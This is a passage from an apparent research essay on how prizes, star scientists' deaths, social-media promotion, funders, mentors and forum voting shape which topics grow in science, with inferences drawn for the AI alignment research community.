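Only two of these studies, those of the internet engineers and the Hughes investigators, compared work that was easier to judge with work that was harder to judge. In both, status mattered most when readers had little other evidence. Engineers relied on a chair's name for drafts that nobody had screened, but not for drafts that a working group had already asked for. Among biologists, a new honour helped recent papers on unfamiliar topics, but did almost nothing for papers that scientists had had years to read and use. *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* cites earlier work that similarly found that academics gave more weight to characteristics such as an author's institution when they were uncertain, as they often are at the frontier of research.

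The size of the status difference probably matters too. Huber and colleagues compared a Nobel laureate with a novice, whereas Azoulay and colleagues studied people who were already eminent, which might explain why Huber's effect is so much larger. But in the Hughes data, both uncertainty about the paper and the winner's earlier standing made a difference, so neither explanation is likely to be enough by itself.

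If this pattern holds generally, names should influence readers more in a young field than in an established one. AI alignment has many of the features that made the Hughes appointment count for more. Its topics are new, its ideas come from several disciplines, and researchers publish much of the work on forums without formal review. But the people in these studies were biologists, engineers, Dutch scientists and reviewers in finance and computer science, so applying the results to alignment is an inference. One reason for caution is that in a field of a thousand people, a diligent reader can know many researchers' work first-hand and so rely less on their reputations.

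The inference also does not apply equally to all alignment research. Other researchers can try a new interpretability method on a public model within weeks if its code is released, so the author's name should soon matter less. An argument about how a superintelligent system would behave is much harder to check, and readers may keep judging it by its author for years. A research agenda is closer to the second case, because it rests on the claim that certain problems will be worth solving.

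A forum could easily test this. For the first day after each post appears, it could show the author's name to a random half of readers and hide it from the rest, as the clerks at the Internet Engineering Task Force did by accident, and then compare votes and comments. If the two groups differed more over theoretical posts than over posts with experiments that anyone could repeat, the inference would look much stronger. Even so, a reader who scores a post higher because of its author has changed only her opinion of the post, not yet what she works on.

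## Do leading scientists decide which topics grow?

A famous name can change a reader's opinion of a paper within an hour, but it is harder to change what she works on. A leading scientist who easily wins attention for a paper may therefore still be unable to make a topic grow.

Topics that leading scientists choose often grow, but this is weak evidence that the scientists caused the growth. Some people become leading scientists because they can tell which problems are about to become solvable, and much of the work that follows their choice might have appeared without them. The same problem applies to topics that grow after a prize, since prize committees are meant to recognise important work.

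One way around this is to study events that change a leader's status or remove the leader altogether, but don't immediately change the topic. Researchers have mainly used prizes and deaths.

### Topics after a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, followed 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines after a scientist associated with the topic won a prize. They associated a winner with a topic if the winner had published at least ten papers on it. Their data cover 405 prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007.

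They matched each prizewinning topic with five others in the same discipline that had no prize but had developed in the same way over the ten years before the prize. They used six measures: papers, citations, the citations of the topic's leading scientists, researchers who stayed, newcomers, and highly cited scientists from the wider discipline. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures up to the year of the prize.

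The prizewinning topics pulled ahead of the comparison topics the year after the prize. Ten years later they produced 40% more papers a year and received 33% more citations. They had 37% more newcomers, nearly half of them new to publishing, and 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists. Funding from the US National Institutes of Health does not seem to explain this, since it stayed flat after the prize among the 2,853 topics with grants from the agency.

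A lead of 40% after ten years means growing about 3.4% a year faster. In Fujimura's oncogene case, by contrast, funded projects rose twelvefold in four years. An average prize may help a topic grow, but something else must account for growth that fast.

Jin and colleagues describe their result as a statistical association and don't claim that prizes cause growth. Their matching excludes topics that were already growing faster, but committee members may know things that publication counts don't yet show, such as unpublished results they heard about at conferences. Only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own comparison topics, compared with about half expected by chance. A committee that influenced nobody could produce the same figure if it could pick the faster-growing of two similar topics 60% of the time. In the cascade model, that accuracy would be a rather weak private signal.

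The timing is weaker evidence than it looks that prizes make topics grow. Jin and colleagues chose comparison topics with the same history up to the prize, so a difference could appear only afterwards, whether the prize caused it or the committee foresaw it. The ten-paper rule may also have favoured topics that went on to grow. Jin and colleagues checked that the winner had published on the topic before the prize, but they describe the ten papers as a total, so some may have come later, and winners had more reason to keep publishing on topics that were thriving.

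Topics grew more when the winner had started on them recently. This would fit with prizes mattering most for topics whose worth was still unclear, as in the study of the Hughes investigators. But committees that honour recent work may also be choosing topics earlier in their growth.

### What happens to the winner's neighbours

A prize might also discourage scientists from working on a topic. Harriet Zuckerman, who interviewed the laureates for Merton's work, pointed out that scientists could take a prize as a sign that a topic has good prospects or that its best problems have already been solved.

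Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, in *Status Spillovers*, looked for such effects among papers close to the work of 393 scientists who became Hughes investigators. They started with 1,950 papers that these scientists had published in the one or two years before their appointment. For each one, they found about 27 older papers on nearly the same subject, using a program run by PubMed, the American government's index of biomedical papers. The program compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords. They then compared each older paper with a random paper on an unrelated subject from the same issue of the same journal.

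Before the appointment, citations to the neighbours and the comparison papers followed almost identical trends. Afterwards, the neighbours received about 7% fewer citations a year than expected, and the gap kept widening. Recent papers lost the most citations, and papers at least seven years old lost none.

Researchers seem to have avoided the winners' topics, rather than simply citing the winners instead of their neighbours. When Reschke and colleagues added the winners' own papers to the analysis, the pattern hardly changed, and the earlier study by Azoulay and colleagues had also found only a small gain for winners' papers. Citations from papers on closely related subjects fell more than two and a half times as much as citations from papers on more distant ones, and the papers that still cited a neighbour had less in common with it than before. Reschke and colleagues suggest that people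 treated the area as the winner's territory and looked for credit elsewhere.

Two results count against the possibility that the neighbouring papers would have lost citations even without the prize, because the winner's paper, published at least two years later, had made them obsolete. Papers by scientists who had worked with the winner before the appointment lost no citations, though a breakthrough should make a collaborator's paper obsolete as quickly as a stranger's. Papers by scientists who worked with the winner only after the appointment did lose citations. The loss also remained when the comparison papers were themselves neighbours of work by similar scientists who had not been appointed.

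The result also held when Reschke and colleagues matched papers by the size or age of their fields, in case the committee tended to honour fields at their peak.

These results are compatible with those of Jin and colleagues. A topic can gain papers and newcomers while its older papers are cited less, because the newcomers cite the winner and one another. The PubMed neighbourhoods are also much narrower than Jin's topics, so researchers can leave the winner's exact problem and still work on the same topic.

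In the least-cited 20 to 30% of areas, a prize increased the neighbours' citations. A young or obscure area apparently gains when one of its members wins a prize, whereas in an established area the prize mainly marks the winner as the area's leading figure.

### When a star scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) used scientists' early deaths to test the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Unlike honours, which committees award, early deaths don't depend on anyone choosing particular scientists.

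The study covered 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents and honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that a scientist's laboratory had produced in the last five years of the scientist's life, a PubMed program found a group of related papers, which was treated as a small subfield. The 3,076 subfields had about 76 papers each when the scientist died. The comparison group was 31,142 subfields around similar papers by elite scientists of about the same age who were still alive.

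After a star scientist's death, her coauthors published about 21% less in her subfields than expected from the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Both figures exclude the star's own papers. Her coauthors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance.

The change was small in absolute terms. An average subfield had about 3.3 papers a year by people who had never worked with the star, so her death added roughly one such paper every three years.

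However, the extra papers were often important. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most cited 1% in biomedicine rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive, so they were not her old rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent research from outside it, and they generally did not overturn the star's work.

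The evidence for cause and effect is stronger here than for prizes. Output in the two groups of subfields followed similar paths before the death, although Azoulay and colleagues had not matched them on output. Some of the stars were ill for a long time and could have arranged their succession, but 41% died suddenly, and the main results hold for sudden and expected deaths separately.

The collaborators' decline looks like the behaviour of followers in the averaging model, who leave a topic after their leader does. But they had also lost a laboratory, a source of grants and a colleague with particular skills, so it is unclear how many had worked on the topic because she thought it worthwhile.

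The newcomers did not publish more overall, because their papers in the star's subfield partly replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. So the star's presence had affected who worked on her topic and what ideas they brought to it much more than how many papers were published on it.

### What had kept the outsiders away

In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. That is far too few for stars blocking their competitors' grants and papers to explain the results.

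A star's eminence alone seems to have discouraged outsiders. Their output rose by about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, compared with an uncertain 4% after the deaths of other stars. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders saw little to gain from challenging a dominant figure in her own field.

Some barriers remained after the star died. The table shows how much non-collaborators' output rose after the death in subfields that had lost one of the more eminent stars, with the subfields split at the median of each measure.

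| Possible barrier | Measure | Increase where the barrier was lower | Increase where it was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | Similarity of the subfield's papers | 22% | 7% |
| Intellectual | Share of references to the subfield's own papers | 17% | 10% |
| Social | How far the subfield's authors form a clique | 14% | 7% |
| Financial | Star's collaborators on grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Financial | Collaborators' share of the subfield's grants | 19% | 9% |
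| Editorial | Editorials written by the collaborators | 16% | 9% |

All the differences point the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Many were not statistically significant, including those for the intellectual and social barriers, and the measures overlap, since a close-knit group may also share methods and grants. Subfields also don't differ on these measures at random, so Azoulay and colleagues treat the comparisons as correlations. The evidence is good that an eminent star deters outsiders, but only suggestive about how the star's allies keep them out once the star is gone.

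It is also unclear whether outsiders should have come sooner. The increase was largest in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". They did not draw this conclusion in the published version, because a leader who controls a young field may help it by getting people to share assumptions and methods, and the prospect of that control may encourage scientists to take risks.

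These deaths show how a star affects a subfield she already dominates, but not whether she could have made it grow when it was new.

### Whose new ideas spread

Studying how a topic begins requires following ideas from their first appearance, including those that failed. In *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023) used software to find nearly 60,000 new terms in scientific papers from 1993 to 2016 and traced them through 38 million publications. They treated each term as an idea instead of relying on citations, because researchers cite papers for many reasons and stop citing the source of an idea once the idea is widely known.

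Ideas spread further when they reached large networks of otherwise unconnected authors. They also did better when people used them consistently, linked them to prominent concepts and could fit them into existing lines of research. These conditions mattered more once an idea was established. According to Cheng and colleagues, the status and resources of an idea's authors matter, but only in combination with how well the idea fits what scientists already know.

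The study's hypothesis about prominence concerns everyone who adopts an idea, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the originator's fame. Prominent people may also adopt ideas because they are already spreading. Tian et al. (2025), in *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners*, cite a finding that prizewinners' ideas spread across more disciplines than equally cited ideas by others. That comparison comes closer to isolating the originator's fame, but prize committees may prefer ideas that are useful in many disciplines.

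Cheng and Weinberg (2025) found in *Marginalized and Overlooked?* that biomedical researchers make too little use of new ideas introduced by women. Women had fewer network connections through which their ideas could spread, and researchers close to them in the network, especially men, were less likely to adopt their ideas than men's ideas. The pattern was similar for underrepresented racial and ethnic minorities. If scientists adopted ideas purely on merit, the originator's sex should make no difference among ideas of equal quality. In a related paper, *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, Cheng and Weinberg found that the effect of an innovator's career age on adoption depends on how far away the potential adopter is in the network.

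These two papers suggest that an idea's early spread depends on its author's contacts, which senior researchers usually have more of. Neither paper measures fame directly. A good idea from someone without such contacts may have to wait until a better-connected person takes it up.

### How far the results apply to alignment

Almost all the evidence that can show whether leading scientists cause topics to grow or only foresee their growth comes from biomedicine. Two of the main studies also share an author and use the same PubMed program to group papers, so an error in the grouping would affect both.

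Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently. They expect insiders to take over where research needs expensive equipment, and newcomers to enter more easily where people work alone or in small groups. Alignment has both kinds of work. Studying how the most capable models behave during training requires access to a company's models and computers, while anyone can post a theoretical argument on a forum. Azoulay and colleagues also leave open whether their results apply to industrial research, where many alignment researchers work.

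The difference in speed is a bigger problem. The effects of prizes and deaths built up over five to ten years, but technical AI safety roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 26% a year. If an honoured alignment topic grew 3.4% a year faster than similar topics, nobody would notice amid such growth. A leader would need a much larger effect than the average prize has in science to start a visible surge of work in alignment. Leaders might have such an effect, because a single post can reach much of a small field in a week, but the biomedical studies don't show it.

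Some barriers are probably lower on a preprint server or a forum, where newcomers can publish without an editor's approval and a star's friends have fewer ways to keep them out. Eminence may still deter outsiders, since the deterrence depended on what they expected from challenging a star and not on her formal power. A graduate student may find it no easier to contradict a famous researcher who can reply in the comments the same day.

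The increase in citations to neighbouring work in little-known areas seems more likely to carry over to alignment than the losses in established ones, because most alignment topics are young. Outside researchers may be unsure whether these topics are respectable, so recognition for one person could make it easier for others to join. Once a topic is well known, the same recognition might lead people to avoid that person's exact problem and work on something nearby.

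In alignment research, it should also be easier to tell whether leading scientists foresaw a topic's growth or caused it, because dated code and forum drafts can show when a project began. Senior researchers also sometimes leave a topic for reasons unrelated to its prospects, such as illness or a government job. If newcomers with different ideas arrived in the following months, that would resemble, on a small scale, the evidence from the star scientists' deaths.

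## Through which posts, mentors, funders and laboratories do a few people reach alignment researchers?

A well-known alignment researcher can influence other people's work through posts, grants, fellowships or software. Some of these channels pass on information, such as the existence of a paper. Others make a topic easier to work on, or pay people to work on it. Researchers have mostly measured the effect of posts, and mostly in fields other than alignment.

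### Two accounts that share papers

Many machine learning researchers hear about new papers on X, formerly Twitter. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for accounts with large audiences that regularly shared new preprints and did not mainly promote their owners' own work. Only two qualified, AK's and Aran Komatsuzaki's. By October 2023 AK had shared 9,171 papers and Komatsuzaki 1,273, half of them within a day of their release. Both are opinion leaders much like those in the two-step flow.

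Weissburg and colleagues paired papers that the accounts had shared with papers they had not. Both papers in a pair had to come from the same year and the same conference or journal, and fall into the same broad groups for number of authors, the authors' total citations and their h-index (the largest number h such that an author has h papers with at least h citations each). From the papers that met these conditions, a program compared titles and abstracts and picked the closest in subject. This matched 6,890 papers shared by AK and 955 shared by Komatsuzaki.

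The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. The papers Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12 for their matches.

The accounts may simply have picked better papers. To check this, Weissburg and colleagues compared the conference review scores of the two papers in each pair. They found no significant difference, but they had scores for only 939 of 7,222 pairs, and reviewers often disagree about a paper's quality.

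They then used the review scores to adjust the result. Shared papers were more likely to be highly cited, by 19 percentage points if "highly cited" meant the top half of the sample, 16 for the top quarter and 9 for the top tenth. From each gap they subtracted the same kind of gap in review scores, which a post should not affect. If the accounts only had good taste, reviewers should also have preferred the papers they shared, and the subtraction would remove the effect. The effect shrank but remained significantly above zero at every threshold.

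Weissburg and colleagues concluded that sharing helps most in the lower ranks, because the gap in percentage points between shared papers and their matches is smaller at the top. In relative terms, the gap in the unadjusted figures is larger at the top. If the two groups are the same size and the top half and top tenth are defined over both groups combined, about 59.5% of shared papers and 40.5% of the others reached the top half, while 14.5% and 5.5% reached the top tenth. A shared paper was then about 1.5 times as likely as its match to be in the top half, and 2.6 times as likely to be in the top tenth.

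The adjustment can only remove differences that reviewers notice and reward. AK might share a paper because it comes from a famous company or has an impressive demonstration, and other people might cite it for the same reasons without having seen the post. Weissburg and colleagues could not match papers by institution because the affiliation data were too patchy. The subject matching was also rough in places, pairing a paper on how language models memorise their training data with one on data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies. If the accounts favoured subjects that were about to become popular, the papers they shared would have gained extra citations even without the posts.

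Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge that only a randomised trial could settle the matter. AK could easily run one by choosing twenty papers worth sharing, sharing a random ten, and comparing the citations of the shared and unshared papers a year later.

### When the papers are chosen at random

Other researchers have run such trials, but not in machine learning. In *If I tweet will you cite later?* (2020), Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues followed up a trial they first reported in 2016. The *International Journal of Public Health* promoted a random half of 130 papers on its blog, Twitter and Facebook, three times each. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* reports a similar trial in the journal *Acta Neurochirurgica*, with a single post per promoted paper.

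A journal's account may have few followers who care about the journal, so Branch, Cȏté and colleagues (2024) used their own accounts in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. The eleven life scientists averaged about 15,000 followers each at the start. Once a month for ten months, each received a randomly chosen paper from a journal in their field and tweeted about it in their usual way. They compared each paper with four others from the same journal and month.

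| Trial | Papers promoted | Papers not promoted | Average citations, promoted | Average citations, not promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonia and colleagues, at least two years later | 65 | 65 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Neurosurgery trial, two years later | 89 | 88 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Branch and colleagues, three years later (Google Scholar) | 110 | 440 | 13.4 | 12.0 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. A fourth trial, *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, also found no significant difference after a year. Three earlier trials that Branch and colleagues reviewed reported gains. One of them had also made the promoted papers free to read for a day. A critic reanalysed the second and found no benefit. The third, with 48 papers, found 17% and 19% more citations in two databases and a non-significant 11% more in another, but its campaign combined tweets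 with press releases, custom graphics and news outlets.

The trials are too small to rule out a modest effect. Tonia and colleagues' result is compatible with anything from 12% fewer citations to 54% more. Branch and colleagues estimated that they would have needed to tweet about 330 papers, three times as many as they did, to detect a 12% gain.

Their other measurements suggest that the true gain is smaller. In the five journals with download data, promoted papers got 3.9 times as many downloads as the others on the day of the tweet. But the average tweet led only 18 people to click through to the paper. If those clicks produced the 1.4 extra citations in the table, about one visitor in thirteen cited the paper. That seems unlikely, since about half of the followers of large scientific accounts are members of the public. Some readers may have come through other people's tweets, though.

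The trials and the matched comparison could both be right. Machine learning researchers use X heavily, post preprints at once and can cite a paper within weeks, whereas ecologists may need years. AK and Komatsuzaki also have far more followers than the accounts in the trials. But the trials removed the influence of the promoter's taste in papers, which Weissburg and colleagues could not do completely, so the matched comparison's figures are best read as an upper limit on the posts' effect.

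*GitScholar* (Guandalino, Müller and colleagues, 2026) correlated papers' likes on Twitter, rather than posts about them, with their citations a year later, on a scale where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.10, or 0.035 among papers with at least one like. The tweets date from 2010 to 2019, and the researchers draw no conclusion about the present from them. Nine of the ten busiest accounts were bots that had written 58% of the tweets, and the researchers removed these and other bots. The weak correlation doesn't show that posts have no effect, since most papers get no attention on Twitter and many of those are cited anyway.

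### What an endorsement adds

In these trials, the people who posted were seldom leading figures in the reader's own specialty, but economists have tested that case. *Can a tweet become a job offer?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a trial with 590 candidates in the 2022–23 academic job market. A research account tweeted every candidate's paper, and senior economists shared a random half of the tweets with their own followers. This sharing raised views by 400% and gave candidates one more campus visit on average, but had no significant effect on the interviews that come before campus visits. Women also received one more job offer. A working paper, *Social Media and Job Market Success* (Qiu, Chen, Cohn and Roth, 2024), had reported similar results.

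The trial can't show whether a hiring committee noticed a candidate it had missed or trusted the senior economist's judgement. Departments also have a limited number of visits to offer, so some of the extra visits may have been taken from candidates in the other half. If so, the difference between the two halves overstates how much an endorsement adds to the total number of visits.

Schwarz and Streyczek (2025), in the preliminary draft *#Science*, studied choice of topic, rather than hiring, among 17,000 economists. Economists who join Twitter differ from those who don't, so the researchers used variation that individuals did not choose. Some fields, such as financial markets, took to Twitter more than others, and economists whose fellow doctoral students worked in those fields were more likely to join. Those who joined for this reason moved towards the topics of other Twitter users and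 away from those of non-users, even within their own field. They also wrote more about subjects that were popular on Twitter, such as cryptocurrency.

This is the closest evidence that a channel changes what researchers study, but the method doesn't rule out influence between classmates. Schwarz and Streyczek control for an economist's own field, university and year of graduation, but fellow students who work on financial markets might still interest someone in cryptocurrency without Twitter.

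### Who pays for alignment research

A grant affects what people do more directly than a post, because it lets them work on a topic full-time whether or not they would have chosen it unpaid. Most grant money in alignment comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed as much as in all of 2025.

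*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest published by the grant platform Manifund, compares Coefficient with other funders. Its figures for Coefficient are slightly higher, probably because the digest defines AI safety more broadly.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
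| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

Coefficient gave 82% of these four funders' money in 2025 and expects to give 59% in 2026. Including smaller funders would lower both shares a little. The four are equivalent to about 1.5 equal funders in 2025 and 2.4 in 2026, using the formula for the effective number of independent opinions. According to the bulletin, its figures are often best guesses and may count some money twice when one funder gives through another.

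The change matters most to people whose topic Coefficient doesn't like, because the other three funders had $90 million between them in 2025 and expect to have $700 million in 2026. However, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time. The new money therefore comes mostly from people who formed their opinions years ago, possibly in conversation with one another.

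These figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own alignment staff, so they describe only the part of the field that depends on grants. According to the bulletin, Coefficient has about 70 staff working on AI safety and made 226 grants in 2025. Its staff may well disagree about topics, but an applicant whom Coefficient turns down has few comparable funders to try. In 2025, alignment funding outside the companies resembled the Dutch system that Bol and colleagues thought might be an extreme case.

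The British government also chooses which alignment research to fund. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The project has since announced its first 60 grants and a total of £27 million (roughly $36 million), about a tenth of what Coefficient committed in 2025. Its partners include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the foundation Schmidt Sciences.

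If eight organisations pool their money in one programme, they make one decision about a topic instead of eight, so a partnership like this has fewer independent opinions than members. Some organisations also depend on overlapping groups of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences among the main supporters of FAR.AI, an alignment research institute. Having several funders protects an institute if one of them leaves, but it is better evidence than having one funder that the institute's topics are good only if each funder assessed them independently.

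Funding can also spread a topic without persuading anyone. Coefficient invites general applications, in which applicants choose the topic, and also publishes requests for proposals, which offer money for topics its staff have chosen. If fifty groups respond to a request, an outsider may assume that all fifty believe in the topic, when perhaps ten do and the other forty needed a grant. One sign of how many believe in it would be how many continue when the money runs out.

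### Mentors who set the topic

Fellowships draw people in all three ways, because fellows learn which problems their mentors think important, get help that makes the work easier to start, and receive a stipend. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, places early-career researchers with established ones for a few months. Applicants usually apply to particular mentors, who choose among them and propose or approve their projects. Anthropic also runs a programme in which its own researchers mentor paid fellows.

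According to one estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish alignment fellowships in 2026, more than three times the field's estimated technical workforce in 2025. Even if most fellows leave the field, mentors will have chosen the first serious project of a large share of the next generation of researchers.

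But a handful of people can't mentor this many fellows. If each mentor supervised five fellows a year, 2,000 fellows would need 400 mentors. The most popular mentors may take more fellows than others, and many mentors may share the views of the few laboratories where they work. Still, a programme with dozens of mentors across many topics probably concentrates attention less than a single famous post does.

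Mentors may influence people they never meet. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and those who hope to impress a mentor have a reason to read her papers and try her methods before they apply. Some will continue with the topic after being rejected, and others may take the rejection as evidence that they lack ability, as some of the Dutch applicants seem to have done.

Paid places in research programmes may influence applicants more than the stated opinions of many of the field's leaders. In 2025 a writer on the same forum counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who did not want to do research. Yet the people the writer consulted, including leaders of AI safety organisations, broadly agreed that roles outside research, such as policy work and running organisations, were harder to fill. The writer said applicants took the existence of research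 programmes as a sign that research was the way to be useful. Others disagreed with parts of this account, and one person with hiring experience replied that it is easier to teach a researcher to manage people than to teach a manager the technical background.

Nobody has shown how much mentors change what fellows go on to study, since people apply to mentors whose topics already interest them. Programmes could find out with the method Bol and colleagues used for grants, comparing the applicants a mentor narrowly accepted with those she narrowly rejected and checking two years later who was working on her topic. If the rejected applicants were working on it almost as often, the mentor mostly selected people who would have done so anyway.

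Another test is what former fellows do when their mentor changes direction. Those who had relied on the mentor's ideas and contacts might also leave the topic, as coauthors tended to after a star scientist's death, while those who had learned a method they could use alone might stay.

### Lists of problems, open models and tools

Laboratories also influence people they don't pay or supervise. In January 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers published a list of technical directions they would like others to pursue. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had worked at Anthropic, had earlier posted a list of 200 open problems in his field, sorted by difficulty.

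A list of research problems saves readers some of the work of finding one that is neither solved nor hopeless, which is valuable to a student who has no supervisor in the field. Its value depends on how its writers chose the problems. Staff at a leading laboratory see models before the public does, so they may know that a problem is about to become urgent. They may equally have listed problems that would be useful to their employer, or that they found interesting but not important enough to work on themselves. Readers can judge this better if the list explains why each problem is included and what its writers have already tried, because otherwise they have only the laboratory's name to go on.

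Software and models make joining far easier still. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. Training hundreds of them takes computing power that few students have, but anyone can download these and begin. Standard methods similarly made it easier for the oncogene researchers Fujimura studied to get started.

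Guandalino and colleagues offer indirect evidence that usable code matters. They trained a program to predict which 1,000 of about 95,000 AI papers would have the most citations a year after publication. Some versions used data on the authors' earlier output, and others used data on how people were using related code on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. One to two weeks after publication, the GitHub data helped more than the author data. Adding GitHub data to a version that already used author data and early citations improved its precision by up to 12 percentage points. About 23% of the AI papers had no mention on GitHub within a year, but almost all of the most cited 1% were mentioned there.

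This doesn't show that code matters more than reputation in general. The program had limited information about authors, and people may star a project on GitHub because a famous laboratory released it. A paper may also attract code because it is already popular. But the correlation between GitHub stars and later citations rose from 0.26 in the 2019 data to 0.37 for papers from 2024–25, so early practical use seems to have become a better sign of which papers will spread.

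Tools influence a field even if their makers don't intend it. People study the models and features that the tools cover, and a topic without tools, such as the behaviour of hypothetical superintelligent systems, looks harder to enter. If a laboratory's staff lose interest in a method, people who took it up because of their opinion may drop it too, but a student can go on using the software for years.

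Laboratories choose topics for their own employees too, though perhaps less strictly than outsiders think. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, a sceptic assumed that leadership directed the large group projects at AI companies. Someone replied that such projects were more common at DeepMind than in universities, but that the assumption about leadership was mostly false.

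### Votes and celebrity on the forums

Readers of LessWrong vote on posts, and the total score, called karma, partly determines how prominently a post appears. Users also collect karma from votes on their posts and comments, and votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. The Alignment Forum, whose posts also appear on LessWrong, keeps a separate score based on its own members' votes.

These voting rules build in cumulative advantage, because people who have pleased readers in the past have more say in what readers see next. Suppose a veteran's strongest vote is worth eight points and a newcomer's ordinary vote is worth one. Three veterans who strongly upvote a post then outweigh 23 newcomers who downvote it. If the veterans vote within the first hour, they also help to decide how many others will see the post, much as early downloads did in the ranked version of the song experiment.

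If karma shows who has written carefully before, weighting votes by karma should pick out good posts better than counting votes equally, just as an average improves when reliable people count for more. But a user who earned karma with essays on economics has the same weight when voting on a proof, though they may judge economics well and proofs poorly.

Votes on a post show readers' opinion of it, and they can also lead to funding. A funder or mentor who has to choose among strangers may look at how their posts were received, so a high score can help an author get a grant.

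A commenter on the Alignment Forum, repeating what others had said, wrote that the forums lack machine learning's established standards of rigour, so trends, personality and celebrity play too large a part in deciding which research the field values. The commenter gave no data. Another writer listed things that benefit people in such a field, including inventing new terms and research directions, using mathematics that impresses more than it proves, and winning the approval of insiders. The same writer thought one safeguard might be that most people in alignment believe the problem is extremely important and would not want to draw effort away from better work to advance their careers.

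In a different forum discussion, one participant observed many new research groups but almost no new agendas, and noted that nearly all the existing agendas were more than five years old. If both observations are right, people get credit for renaming or extending an old agenda more often than for starting one.

Someone who found this surprising replied with three possible explanations. The community may encourage people to be modest about their own ideas. The first people to enter a field may be unusually talented. Or alignment may be so hard that newcomers find it easier to join an existing agenda than to create one, while the founders had none to join.

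This last explanation is also a defence of joining an existing agenda. Someone new to alignment who does so finds people who can check her work, code to build on and problems of manageable size. Her own opinion of which agenda is best may be little better than a guess, so she loses little by following someone more experienced. She probably contributes more with one solid result on someone else's agenda than with a new agenda that nobody reads.

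If every newcomer joins an agenda because it already exists, the agendas of the first few people will keep growing whether or not they were the best available, like the topic that drew the first few papers in the urn model. So the advice to join an existing agenda is sound for most newcomers but harms the field if all of them follow it. A funder could offset some of this harm by paying a few people to develop alternatives, without expecting most of these to succeed.

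### Whom people defer to

Channels matter most when people accept a conclusion without checking it. On one question, AI timelines, researchers have asked people directly whose conclusions they accept. Timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some advanced level, such as doing most work as well as people can. They affect which topics researchers choose, because a project that needs fifteen years is a poor choice for someone who expects such systems in five.

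Sam Clarke worried in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) that everyone was treating everyone else's forecast as independent, when all the forecasts might trace back to the same ten or so people. Clarke asked readers whom they deferred to most, second most and third most, and 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum replied in October 2022.

The two most common answers, each given at least twice as often as any other, were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for Open Philanthropy. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, one of the founders of Open Philanthropy, came next, well ahead of everyone else.

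Clarke and a colleague also grouped people whose forecasts rested on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one group and named it after Open Philanthropy, though they attached no significance to the name. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the field's largest funder, and it was also connected with some of the field's most trusted forecasts. A researcher who adopted those forecasts and then applied to the foundation for a grant would have met the same assumptions there.

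The survey is small and four years old, and its respondents chose to take part. It also didn't measure how much weight people gave to each name. It may well understate deference, because some of the less common names may themselves have deferred to the famous ones, and because people like to think they have their own view. One respondent later suspected that they had claimed an independent opinion while holding a mixture of confusion, intuition and beliefs picked up from friends. Forecasts by Cotra and Kokotajlo had influenced this person more than the forecasting methods seemed to justify.

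One reader who replied to Clarke's post recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they expected AI to pass a certain threshold soon. They said they knew many smart people who thought so. A couple of those had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. Hassabis may well have known more than anyone else in the chain, but the dozen people added no evidence to his opinion, and someone who counted them as a dozen independent opinions would have been right by luck.

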